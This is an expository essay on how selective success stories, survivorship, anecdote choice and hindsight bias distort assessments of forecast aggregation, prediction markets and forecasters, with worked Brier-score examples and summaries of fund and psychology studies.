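# How selective success stories distort our assessment of forecasting and aggregation methods

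## Forecasts, aggregation and three kinds of selection

In 1906 about 800 visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, each paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The average of their guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

The journalist James Surowiecki opened his book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with that story. The Marginalian's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reprints the passage, in which he calls the crowd's judgment "essentially perfect". The story is probably the best-known argument for forecast aggregation, which means combining many people's predictions into one. Some websites collect probabilities from volunteers and publish the median. Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed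 in a US government forecasting tournament in the 2010s, picked roughly the top 2% of its scorers, called them superforecasters and combined their answers. People now use all of these methods for questions about artificial intelligence, such as when AI systems will reach some ability or how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

Advocates tend to make the case with a handful of striking successes. Surowiecki's introduction, as Times Higher Education's *Delusions of the masses* (2004) recounts, begins with the ox and ends with the lost US submarine Scorpion, which was found 220 yards from the spot a group had jointly picked. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) went back to the original papers on the ox and found the average guess even closer than Surowiecki had reported. But even an accurate story leaves open whether the method would work again on a question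 nobody can answer yet. A story counts as evidence about a method only if somebody wrote the forecast down in advance and there is a fixed way of scoring it. One also needs to know how often people tried the same thing, what happened the other times, and how well a simpler way of guessing would have done.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that someone attaches to an event before the outcome is known, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. It can be scored only after the question is resolved, which means settled by a stated rule once the outcome is known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't fit them. It scores neither kind. This is fair to forecasters who read the question in different but reasonable ways,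 but it means that even a careful record covers only the questions that could be settled as worded.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the usual score while working at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and need halving before anyone compares them with recent ones.)

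If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04. The score is their average, 0.18. This is better than the 0.25 that a forecaster who always says 50% would get whatever happens. Nearly all of the 0.18 comes from giving 0.7 to an event that did not happen.

The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a simpler rule, under which your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, a person who says 5% averages 0.80 under that rule, while a person who gives the true 17% averages 0.72. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes 80% can expect to score 0.16 by saying 80%, 0.17 by saying 90%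 and 0.20 by claiming certainty. On a single question, though, exaggeration can still improve the score. If the event happens, the person who claimed certainty scores a perfect 0 and the person who said 80% scores 0.04. A single success therefore makes whoever was most overconfident in the right direction look best, and it takes many questions for the harm from overconfidence to show.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Assessing it also takes many questions, and three forecasts are too few to show it either way. Calibration isn't enough by itself. Someone who says "30% chance of rain" every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier also argued in 1950 that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 or 1,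 provided the outcomes match them.

### Five forecasts, one number

An aggregation method is a rule that turns many people's forecasts into one. Suppose five people give the same event probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.56. Their median, the middle value, is 0.70, and it would stay at 0.70 if the lowest forecast fell from 0.1 to 0.01. A weighted average counts some people more than others, usually based on their records. The result is 0.62 if the person who said 0.9 counts double, and 0.48 if the person who said 0.1 does. Wallis points out that a one-off contest like the one at Plymouth provides no past records on which to base weights.

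A market combines the five forecasts differently. Suppose each person has a dollar to spend on Yes contracts, which pay a dollar if the event happens, or No contracts, which pay a dollar if it doesn't. The two prices add up to a dollar. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, work out where the price settles for a small group like this. Traders who care only about expected winnings spend their whole dollar on whichever side looks underpriced to them, and here the Yes price settles at 60 cents. At that price, three people spend three dollars on Yes and get five contracts, which matches the five No contracts the other two buy with two dollars at 40 cents each. The strength of a person's belief affects the price only by determining which side they buy, so the price would stay the same if the person at 0.9 moved to 0.99.

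So the price is not, in general, the average opinion. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that with a large population of such traders, a price of 0.60 is compatible with a mean belief anywhere between 0.36 and 0.84. The result changes if traders are more cautious. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money, a trader who believes p and sees a lower price m stakes only the fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of their money on Yes. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that the price then equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which for five equally rich people is the plain mean, 0.56. If the event happens, the trader who said 0.9 ends up with $1.61 and the one who said 0.1 with 18 cents, so the next price gives more weight to the trader who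 was right. The weights therefore depend on the traders' past records.

If Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) are right in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, this should not much worry people who read prices as probabilities. They tried a range of attitudes to risk and found that price and mean belief were usually within about a percentage point of each other when opinions were moderately spread. The gap grew when opinions were further apart, and Manski's all-or-nothing traders were the extreme case.

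The five people, then, can yield quite different forecasts depending on the rule:

| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Weighted, the 0.9 counts double | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Weighted, the 0.1 counts double | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Market, traders stake everything | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
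| Market, equally rich Kelly traders | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Whether or not the event occurs, some method in the table will look good afterwards. If it occurs, someone can report that the median forecast was right. If it doesn't, someone can praise the decision to trust the pessimist.

Over many questions, the gaps between simple rules are mostly small, and their ranking changes from one dataset to the next. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives scores on 1,610 questions with ten machine forecasts each: 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1138 for the median and 0.1182 for a single forecast picked at random. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used human tournament forecasts, the median generally beat the mean. *Predicting replicability* (2021) covers forecasts of whether published findings would hold up when other scientists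 repeated the studies. The mean had the largest average absolute error there, at 0.422, compared with 0.412 for the median and 0.39 for the share of people who thought success more likely than not. The market price beat all three. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, concludes that few elaborate schemes outperform the simple average.

Researchers often choose an aggregation rule by testing several on forecasts of events with known outcomes and keeping the one that performs best, as *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes. One popular candidate is extremizing, which pushes an average forecast closer to 0 or 1. Choosing a rule this way is fine as long as researchers then test it on new questions. Its score on the questions used to select it is biased in its favor, because picking the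 best score favors rules that were lucky on those questions.

### Memory, survival and the storyteller

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) summarises research showing that people also remember their own forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. A forecaster who gave a war a 40% chance might recall, after it breaks out, having said 65%. A dated written record corrects this error of memory, but it doesn't stop the war from looking obvious. That can also hurt forecasters, because an honest 30% on something that then happened can look like a blunder.

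Survivorship means judging a group by the members that remain visible after the failures have dropped out. Suppose ten newsletters forecast the stock market and seven close after bad calls. A new subscriber who compares the remaining three concludes that newsletter writers are fairly good forecasters. This can happen even if everyone remembers the forecasts perfectly, because the seven that failed are missing from the comparison.

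Anecdote selection means choosing which cases to tell because of how they turned out, and it can happen even when every result is kept. If a company runs forty internal prediction markets, keeps all the results, and sends someone to a conference to describe the one that correctly predicted a late product launch, the choice of story creates the bias, even if the storyteller is honest. In an exchange that Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* reproduces, Surowiecki says the ox interests him because it "captures, in a single example, just how powerful group judgments can be." That is a good reason to open a book with it, but it also means choosing a case by its result.

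Critics can be selective too. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that the Metaculus community's worst forecast, judged by its final prediction, was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default. FTX collapsed in late 2022. An article about that question alone would make the site look useless, and would be about as informative as the ox example.

### The denominator and the comparator

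The denominator is the full set of forecasts or attempts from which a reported success was drawn. The three forecasts from earlier have a Brier score of 0.18 together, but someone who reports only the first can claim 0.01, and someone who leaves out the 0.7 can claim 0.025. The ox story covers one contest out of an unknown and probably large number. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, a letter written soon after Galton's article, mentions that such weight-judging contests were "very popular in Cornwall", just across the river from Plymouth.

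Even with a complete list of questions, an evaluator must choose which forecasts on each question to count. In March 2023 the Metaculus community's Brier score was 0.092 based on the forecasts standing at resolution. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.126 for the same record averaged over the whole time the questions were open. The second score is worse because forecasts improve as the answer gets closer. Neither figure is wrong, but someone who needs to know something a year ahead should prefer the second, or a stricter measure.

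A comparator is the forecast that a method must beat, such as a base rate, a simple model or an individual expert. The weakest one in common use is a constant 50%. In the three-question example the event happened one time in three, and saying "one third" each time would have scored 0.22, which cuts the forecaster's lead from 0.07 to 0.04. Brier made this comparison for ten real rain forecasts. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a constant 30%, the actual frequency of rain in the sample, scored 0.42. He added that a forecaster has to estimate that frequency in advance from past weather, and that a constant 20% would have scored slightly worse, at 0.44.

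*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* applies the same check to Metaculus, using a base rate built from earlier questions in each category. Across all questions, the base rate scored about 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%, and the community scored 0.127. The community's lead was fairly small on questions about AI, where it scored 0.210 and the base rate scored 0.248.

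The Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores, an algebraic fact that *AIA Forecaster* also relies on. If the event happens, the five people above have an average score of 0.288, and their mean forecast scores 0.194. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.408 and 0.314. The advantage is 0.094 either way, which is exactly the variance of the five forecasts, and it would be the same if those forecasts had been random guesses. The mean forecast of any crowd whose members disagree at all will therefore beat the average of its members' scores, so this result is no evidence that the crowd knew anything.

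A good individual forecaster is harder for an aggregate to beat, but has to be chosen beforehand. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tests whether several weaker AI forecasters can jointly outdo the strongest one. The researchers identified the strongest forecaster, and the weaker ones eligible for the pool, by their scores on the same questions they used for the comparison, and they state openly that this makes the exercise retrospective. Choosing the strongest forecaster this way probably sets a high bar for the pool, since the top score on any test contains some luck, but nobody could have made either selection before the answers were known.

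The natural comparator for the crowd at Plymouth would have been a butcher. But Perry-Coste suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers or others who judged the meat on live cattle as part of their work. If so, the crowd was made up mostly of experts, and the contest provided no separate expert to compare it with. The prizewinner isn't a suitable comparator, because no one could have identified the winner before the carcass was weighed.

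## How selection alone produces impressive track records

With about 800 entrants at Plymouth, somebody was bound to guess close to the ox's weight, even if nobody there could judge cattle. The more people try, the better the best record that luck alone is likely to produce, and for yes/no questions this is easy to calculate.

Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one person will have a perfect record. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. There are also ten ways to get exactly nine right, so on average about 11 people will get nine or more. With 100 people, the chance of at least one perfect record is about 9%, and with 10,000 it is close to certain. Someone who hears only about the winner can't tell whether 100, 1,000 or 10,000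 people took part.

A perfect record is still some evidence of ability. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people are skilled and get each question right 70% of the time, while the other 990 guess. Each skilled person has a 2.8% chance of a perfect record, so the ten produce 0.28 perfect records on average, while the guessers produce 0.97. The probability that someone with a perfect record is skilled is therefore 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.97), or about 23%, up from 1%. The record holder is still probably a guesser, and will on average get only between five and six of the next ten right.

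The calculation assumes that the questions are hard and their answers unrelated. If the obvious answer is right nine times in ten, anyone who always gives it has a 35% chance of a perfect record on ten questions. If all ten questions ask whether some share will rise this month, a person who says "yes" throughout is mostly making one bet on the market. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell, a Warwick Business School professor who studies luck and forecasting, discusses the statistician Nate Silver, who called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election. Denrell thought Silver a good predictor but added that many others had forecast much the same thing. Most of those states were never in doubt, and polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states, so the 50 correct calls amounted to far fewer than 50 separate tests.

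### The stockbroker's letters

An old swindle deliberately produces a perfect forecasting record. A man who claims to be a stockbroker writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half of them that a certain share will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who got the correct prediction, splits them in half again, and continues this way each week. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, and the man offers to sell that person an eleventh.

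*Predictions About the Prediction Scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) describes a smaller version with 32 people and a run of sports events. After three events, four people have seen only correct predictions. They point out that a swindler could use email to skip the waiting by putting several predictions into one message and sending each possible combination to a different batch of addresses. The few who get the right combination would be convinced after a single mailing.

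Any particular recipient had a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving ten correct letters by luck, but the broker knew from the start that somebody would receive them. That person could uncover the trick by asking to see the letters sent to everyone else, but not by studying his own.

### How much a success story should change one's mind

Stories about forecasts pass through a similar filter without anyone planning it. The economist Steven Levitt said on the show Freakonomics that people who make a wild prediction that comes true have a strong incentive to keep reminding everyone, while nobody gains much by listing the predictions that failed. His mother, who considered herself a psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two predictions.

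It is possible to work out how much this filter weakens a story. Let a method succeed with probability h. Let people tell a success with probability t1 and a failure with probability t0. Out of all attempts, a fraction h·t1 become told successes and a fraction (1 − h)·t0 become told failures. The share of told stories that are successes is therefore

h·t1 / (h·t1 + (1 − h)·t0).

Suppose a good method has h = 0.8 and a useless one has h = 0.5. The likelihood ratio is the share of successes among stories told about the good method, divided by the same share for the useless method. Multiplying the prior odds that a method is good by this ratio gives the odds after hearing one success story. If the ratio is 1, the story should not change the odds.

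| How people tell stories | Successes among told stories, h = 0.8 | Successes among told stories, h = 0.5 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures equally often | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| t1 = 0.9, t0 = 0.1 | 97% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Failures never | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| t1 = 0.1, t0 = 0.9 | 31% | 10% | 3.1 |

Someone who starts out thinking the two methods equally likely should move to 62% for the good one after hearing a success story from a neutral source. If the source reports nine in ten successes but only one in ten failures, they should move only to 52%. Ten independent success stories multiply the odds by about 110 if the sources are neutral, but by only about 2.2 if they are biased in this way. If people never report failures, even a thousand success stories should leave the odds unchanged.

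In the last row, the storytellers are critics who mostly pass on failures. A success that gets through that filter is strong evidence for the method, and another failure from the same critics is weak evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.77. With enthusiasts it is the other way round, and a failure that they admit to has a ratio of 0.27. In general a story is informative when it goes against the habits of the person telling it. (All this assumes that people tell stories about good and bad methods at the same rates, which they may not.)

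The answer changes when the number of attempts is known. Suppose a company announces in advance that it will run one forecasting trial, and the people who report on it have the same habits as in the second row. They will report a success with probability 0.72 if the method is good and 0.45 if it is useless, so the ratio returns to 1.6. Hearing nothing is now evidence too, with probability 0.26 if the method is good and 0.50 if it is useless, so silence should roughly halve the odds that the method works.

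The effect is larger with several attempts. Suppose people report every success and no failures, and there are four reports. If there were five attempts, one failed, and four successes in five favor the good method by 2.6 to 1. If there were eight attempts, the reports would be the same, but four successes in eight favor the useless method by 6 to 1.

### Picking the top 2%

Choosing the best performers introduces a bias even when the record is complete. Each person's score can be treated as skill, which lasts from round to round, plus luck, which is drawn afresh each time. People with the highest scores tend to have had both skill and good luck. In the next round they keep the skill but have only average luck, so their scores tend to fall, an effect called regression to the mean.

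Suppose 1,000 forecasters take part in a tournament where higher scores are better. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and half of their variance comes from skill and half from luck. The top 20 forecasters will average about 124. Half of their 24-point lead over the average is luck, so they should average about 112 in the next round. Only three or four of them will finish in the top 20 again.

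The 124 overstates how good the group is, but the drop to 112 doesn't show that its 20 members have lost their skill or never had any. Their skill hasn't changed, and 112 is still better than nearly nine in ten of the original scores. The size of the drop depends on how much of the variation in scores came from skill. If skill accounted for only 20% of the variance, the same group would drop to 105, and if everyone had been guessing, it would drop to 100.

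The correlation between people's scores in two separate rounds estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill, provided luck is independent between rounds. Asking more questions increases that share. With four times as many questions per round, the variance due to luck falls to a quarter, and skill goes from 50% of the total to 80%. The top 20 would then average 119 instead of 124 in the first round, but they would still average 115 in the second. The Good Judgment Project selected about the same fraction of its forecasters as superforecasters, and their scores in later years show how much of their early success was luck.

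### Bold forecasters who were right

In the cases discussed so far, a spectacular success is weak evidence of skill or no evidence at all, but under some conditions it is evidence of poor judgment. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional economic forecasts.

*The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's university, NYU Stern, explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who take account of everything they know seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to an uncertain signal predict them more often, and so are right about them more often.

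An example with illustrative numbers (not Denrell and Fang's) shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an economic quantity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to the true outcome plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the signal's variance is noise, so the best forecast is half the signal. A careful forecaster who predicts this has an average squared error of 0.5, while a credulous forecaster who takes the signal at face value has an average squared error of 1.

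If we call any value above 2 extreme, the outcome is extreme about 2.3% of the time. The credulous forecaster correctly predicts an extreme outcome in about 1.5% of all forecasts, and the careful forecaster does so in about 0.14%. The credulous forecaster therefore has about ten times as many spectacular successes, despite having twice the error. If the two types are equally common, about ten of every eleven such successes come from credulous forecasters.

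The credulous forecaster makes many more extreme predictions, and only 18% of them come true, compared with 61% of the careful forecaster's. Anyone who saw every extreme prediction, instead of just the correct ones, could easily tell which forecaster to trust.

But why a forecaster is bold matters. Someone with perfect foresight would predict every extreme outcome, which occurs 2.3% of the time, and so would make more correct extreme calls than either of the other two. A correct bold call points to poor judgment only among people who are bold mostly because they overreact, and it points to skill among people who are bold mostly because they have better information. We can't determine from theory which of these describes real forecasters.

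Denrell and Fang studied seven consecutive rounds of the Wall Street Journal's Survey of Economic Forecasts, from July 2002 to July 2005. Every six months, the survey asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They then compared how often each economist had correctly predicted extreme outcomes with that economist's overall accuracy.

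The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. A post hostile to the study on the markets blog Daily Speculations reports a correlation of 0.53 between the extreme-forecast measure and average error. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. According to Denrell, that person's forecasts missed by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others.

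Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data. Sohn had expected high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Each of these cases is a single person whom the researchers picked because of a striking result, and two poor rankings are as weak evidence of Sohn's long-run ability as one good one. The correlation is better evidence because it includes all the forecasters.

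Daily Speculations objects that the result is close to automatic, because people who often stray far from the consensus will have large errors. Straying far from the consensus does produce both more extreme successes and more errors, but only if the consensus is usually nearer the truth. If the bold economists had known something the others didn't, their errors would have been smaller and the correlation negative. The data could therefore have contradicted the hypothesis, but they did not.

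The blog's complaint about the length of the data is harder to answer, because three years is short and the period contained no US recession. The study's definition of "extreme" is also weak in places. US short-term interest rates were near 1% for much of 2003 and 2004, when a forecast 20% away from the average could differ from it by only 0.2 percentage points. Getting such a forecast right isn't much like foreseeing a financial crisis, which is how the press mostly presented the finding. Warwick Business School wrote that the experts with a big win were the worst forecasters "over the long term", which is a strong conclusion to draw from three years of data and a correlation that allows for many exceptions.

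In discussing the study, FT Alphaville brings up the economist Nouriel Roubini, who was famous for a 2006 speech warning of the coming housing collapse. It argues that the speech was impressive for its reasoning and would have been useful even if he had been wrong about how bad the recession would be. This seems a good reason to read Roubini's arguments, but whether to believe his next forecast depends on how often such arguments have led him to the right answer.

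The Wall Street Journal also ranked its forecasters every year, and Big Think noticed that a different person came first almost every time. The article about the winners that accompanied the 2012 ranking didn't mention how they had done before. Because the winner changed so often, first place in a single year is a poor guide to whom to consult in the next. This doesn't show that all the economists were equally good, since even in the tournament above, where half of the variance was skill, most of the top 20 dropped out of that group in the next round.

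### Funds that no longer exist

Investment funds provide much longer records than economists do, but many of the funds have closed. Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, examined the evidence that mutual funds with good past returns go on to have good future returns. They showed that this pattern can appear in a sample of surviving funds even if past returns predict nothing, as long as some funds are riskier than others.

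Suppose 200 funds, 100 cautious and 100 risky, have managers with no skill. Each year, a cautious fund is equally likely to gain or lose 2%, and a risky fund is equally likely to gain or lose 20%. Any fund that loses 20% closes. If the results match these odds, 25 risky funds remain after two years, all of which gained 20% twice. All 100 cautious funds remain too, with an average return of zero. A researcher who has data only on the surviving funds will find that every fund that gained 20% in the first year did so again in the second. With the closed funds included, 50 funds gained 20% in the first year, and their average return in the second was zero. The survivors also averaged 4% a year, although the average across all funds was zero.

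Brown and his co-authors gave numerical examples in which this effect was strong enough to explain the published evidence that past returns predict future ones. Whether it did explain that evidence depends on when funds close. Suppose a risky fund closes only after losing 20% two years in a row. Among the survivors, funds that lost money in the first year all gained 20% in the second, because those that lost again closed. Funds that gained in the first year averaged zero in the second. The survivors' records then suggest that poor performers recover and that past success predicts nothing, or even predicts worse returns. In the simulations in *Survivorship bias and attrition effects in measures of performance persistence*, Carpenter and Lynch (1999) found that when survival depended on several periods of performance, the bias produced false reversals, even with funds of differing risk.

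Real funds seem to be closer to the second case. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), using a large US dataset, found signs that funds close after several poor years rather than just one. Looking only at survivors weakened the evidence that good performance persists, so a critic who dismissed that evidence as a product of survivorship was probably wrong about the direction of the bias.

The same study measured how much survivorship inflates average returns. The bias was only 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years, which compounds to about 16% over 15 years. It grows because a longer sample gives more funds time to fail and drop out. A long record is normally more trustworthy than a short one, but among survivors it also reflects more selection.

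Long survival can also be a misleading sign of individual skill. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 0 or 1. A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term that was drawn once and kept for life, as a company might benefit for decades from a lucky start. In every period the worst 10% closed and new firms replaced them. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When very large values of luck were much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

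This happens because only firms with enormous performance last that long, and skill adds only one point. With the second kind of luck, a firm with a performance of 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled, while a firm with a performance of 10 has a 55% chance, because reaching 10 takes huge luck with or without skill. The result depends on luck that lasts. When every firm drew new luck in each period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions, because past luck no longer helped a firm survive.

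## Experiments on hindsight and on trust in lucky predictors

The calculations above assume that people who hear a success story weigh it correctly. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested this assumption in experiments by showing people a forecast, a decision or a forecaster along with the outcome.

### Endings supplied by the experimenter

Baruch Fischhoff began this research with his doctoral experiments at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), about 370 students at two Israeli universities read short passages about events they were unlikely to know about. The passages described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy patients. Each passage came with four possible outcomes, and students divided 100% among them according to how likely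 each had been, given the passage.

One group in five got only the passage. The other four groups also got a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what really happened, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four endings were false. These are the average answers of one set of 100 students, 20 to a group, about the Gurkha war:

| Outcome | Probability from students given no ending | Probability from students given this ending |
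|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, supplying an ending raised the probability assigned to it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of people gave the ending a probability of 100%. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

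Raising the probability isn't necessarily a mistake, because outcomes are evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two red and two blue and the fifth is blue, the estimated chance of drawing blue should rise, from 50% to 57% if every mix was equally likely to begin with. The mistake would be to claim one would have said 57% before the fifth draw.

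Fischhoff tested for that mistake directly. He gave 80 more students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They still put the supplied ending 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high. Neither figure is reliably smaller than the original 10.8, so people could hardly set the answer aside even when asked to. (A related problem arises when researchers test AI systems on past questions whose answers the systems may have seen.)

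Hindsight bias doesn't obviously help success stories. People who learn that a crowd foresaw an event tend to think anybody would have foreseen it, and so give the crowd less credit. The bias also makes reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong look like blunders. On its own, then, it is more likely to make people underrate other people's forecasts than overrate them. It favors forecasters mainly when they describe their own records.

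### Remembering one's own forecasts

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this with President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before a trip, students estimated the probabilities of 15 possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao or announcing that the trip had been a success. Two weeks to several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates and to say which events they believed had happened.

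The main results cover 116 students. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% in the groups questioned two weeks after a trip and 84% in the groups that recalled their forecasts months after making them. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from chance.

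According to a line fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and then believed it had happened would remember having given it about 61%. That figure is rough, because some points on the line rest on five or fewer answers.

The effect on apparent calibration was large. The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened, so they seemed to have met few surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of someone who is caught off guard by an event they had given a 30% chance, and who later remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to prepare better for 50% events, and will then be just as unprepared for the next 30% event.

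### How large and how reliable the effect is

To compare such experiments, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation of individual answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and got an average of 0.39. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as likelier than about 65% of uninformed people do. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had reviewed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 on the same scale, which they called small. They estimated that between 0% and 27% of people might make a different decision because of hindsight bias, depending on the task and on what people learned about the outcome.

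Both reviews found larger effects with "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, than with other material. In the review by Guilbault and colleagues, the other material was real events and case histories, which are closer to what a user of forecasts has to judge. Both averages may also be too high. Of the 95 studies in the 2004 review, 83 had been published, and its average leaves out results whose effect size was missing. Studies that find no effect are harder to publish and often report fewer figures, so the evidence for hindsight bias may be selective in the same way as success stories.

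Recent replications with larger samples have had conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. With 608 people, they also repeated a 1977 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Fischhoff asked people about the results of scientific studies, and found an effect of 0.40. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12.

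FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's study. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, has nearly the same title as the Brazilian study and the same additional questions about depressive symptoms. The two may therefore come from one project, in which case a simple count overstates how often the study fails to replicate. Weighting the 0.60 and the 0.12 by sample size gives 0.44, close to the 2004 average. That is a crude way to combine such different results, and it doesn't explain why they differ.

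Some of what these experiments measure may also be ordinary learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis and colleagues, in which people misremembered their old estimates even when they had learned only the true values of other things of the same kind. They also got better at estimating things they had not yet judged. They had learned about the subject and could no longer tell how little they used to know.

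### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described it in 1988 after experiments in which students read about medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon was deciding whether to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients died from the operation. Students rated the surgeon's thinking as better if the man lived than if he died, although the surgeon knew the same facts in both versions. The students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings. A preregistered online replication in 2023, with nearly 700 people, found a larger bias than the original.

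If observers don't know what a decision maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision maker knew something useful. Baron and Hershey ruled out this reason for giving credit by stating the odds. With forecasting methods, observers usually don't know how good the method's information was, so a correct call deserves some credit. The previous section showed how little credit it deserves when storytellers pass on mostly successes. The experiments suggest that people would give too much credit even if they could see everything the forecasters had seen.

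*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (2016) discusses a case from outside the laboratory, the 2009 earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A group of scientists and an official had assessed the risk six days earlier, and in 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Writers on hindsight pick this case because it is vivid, so it is weak evidence of how often courts reason from hindsight.

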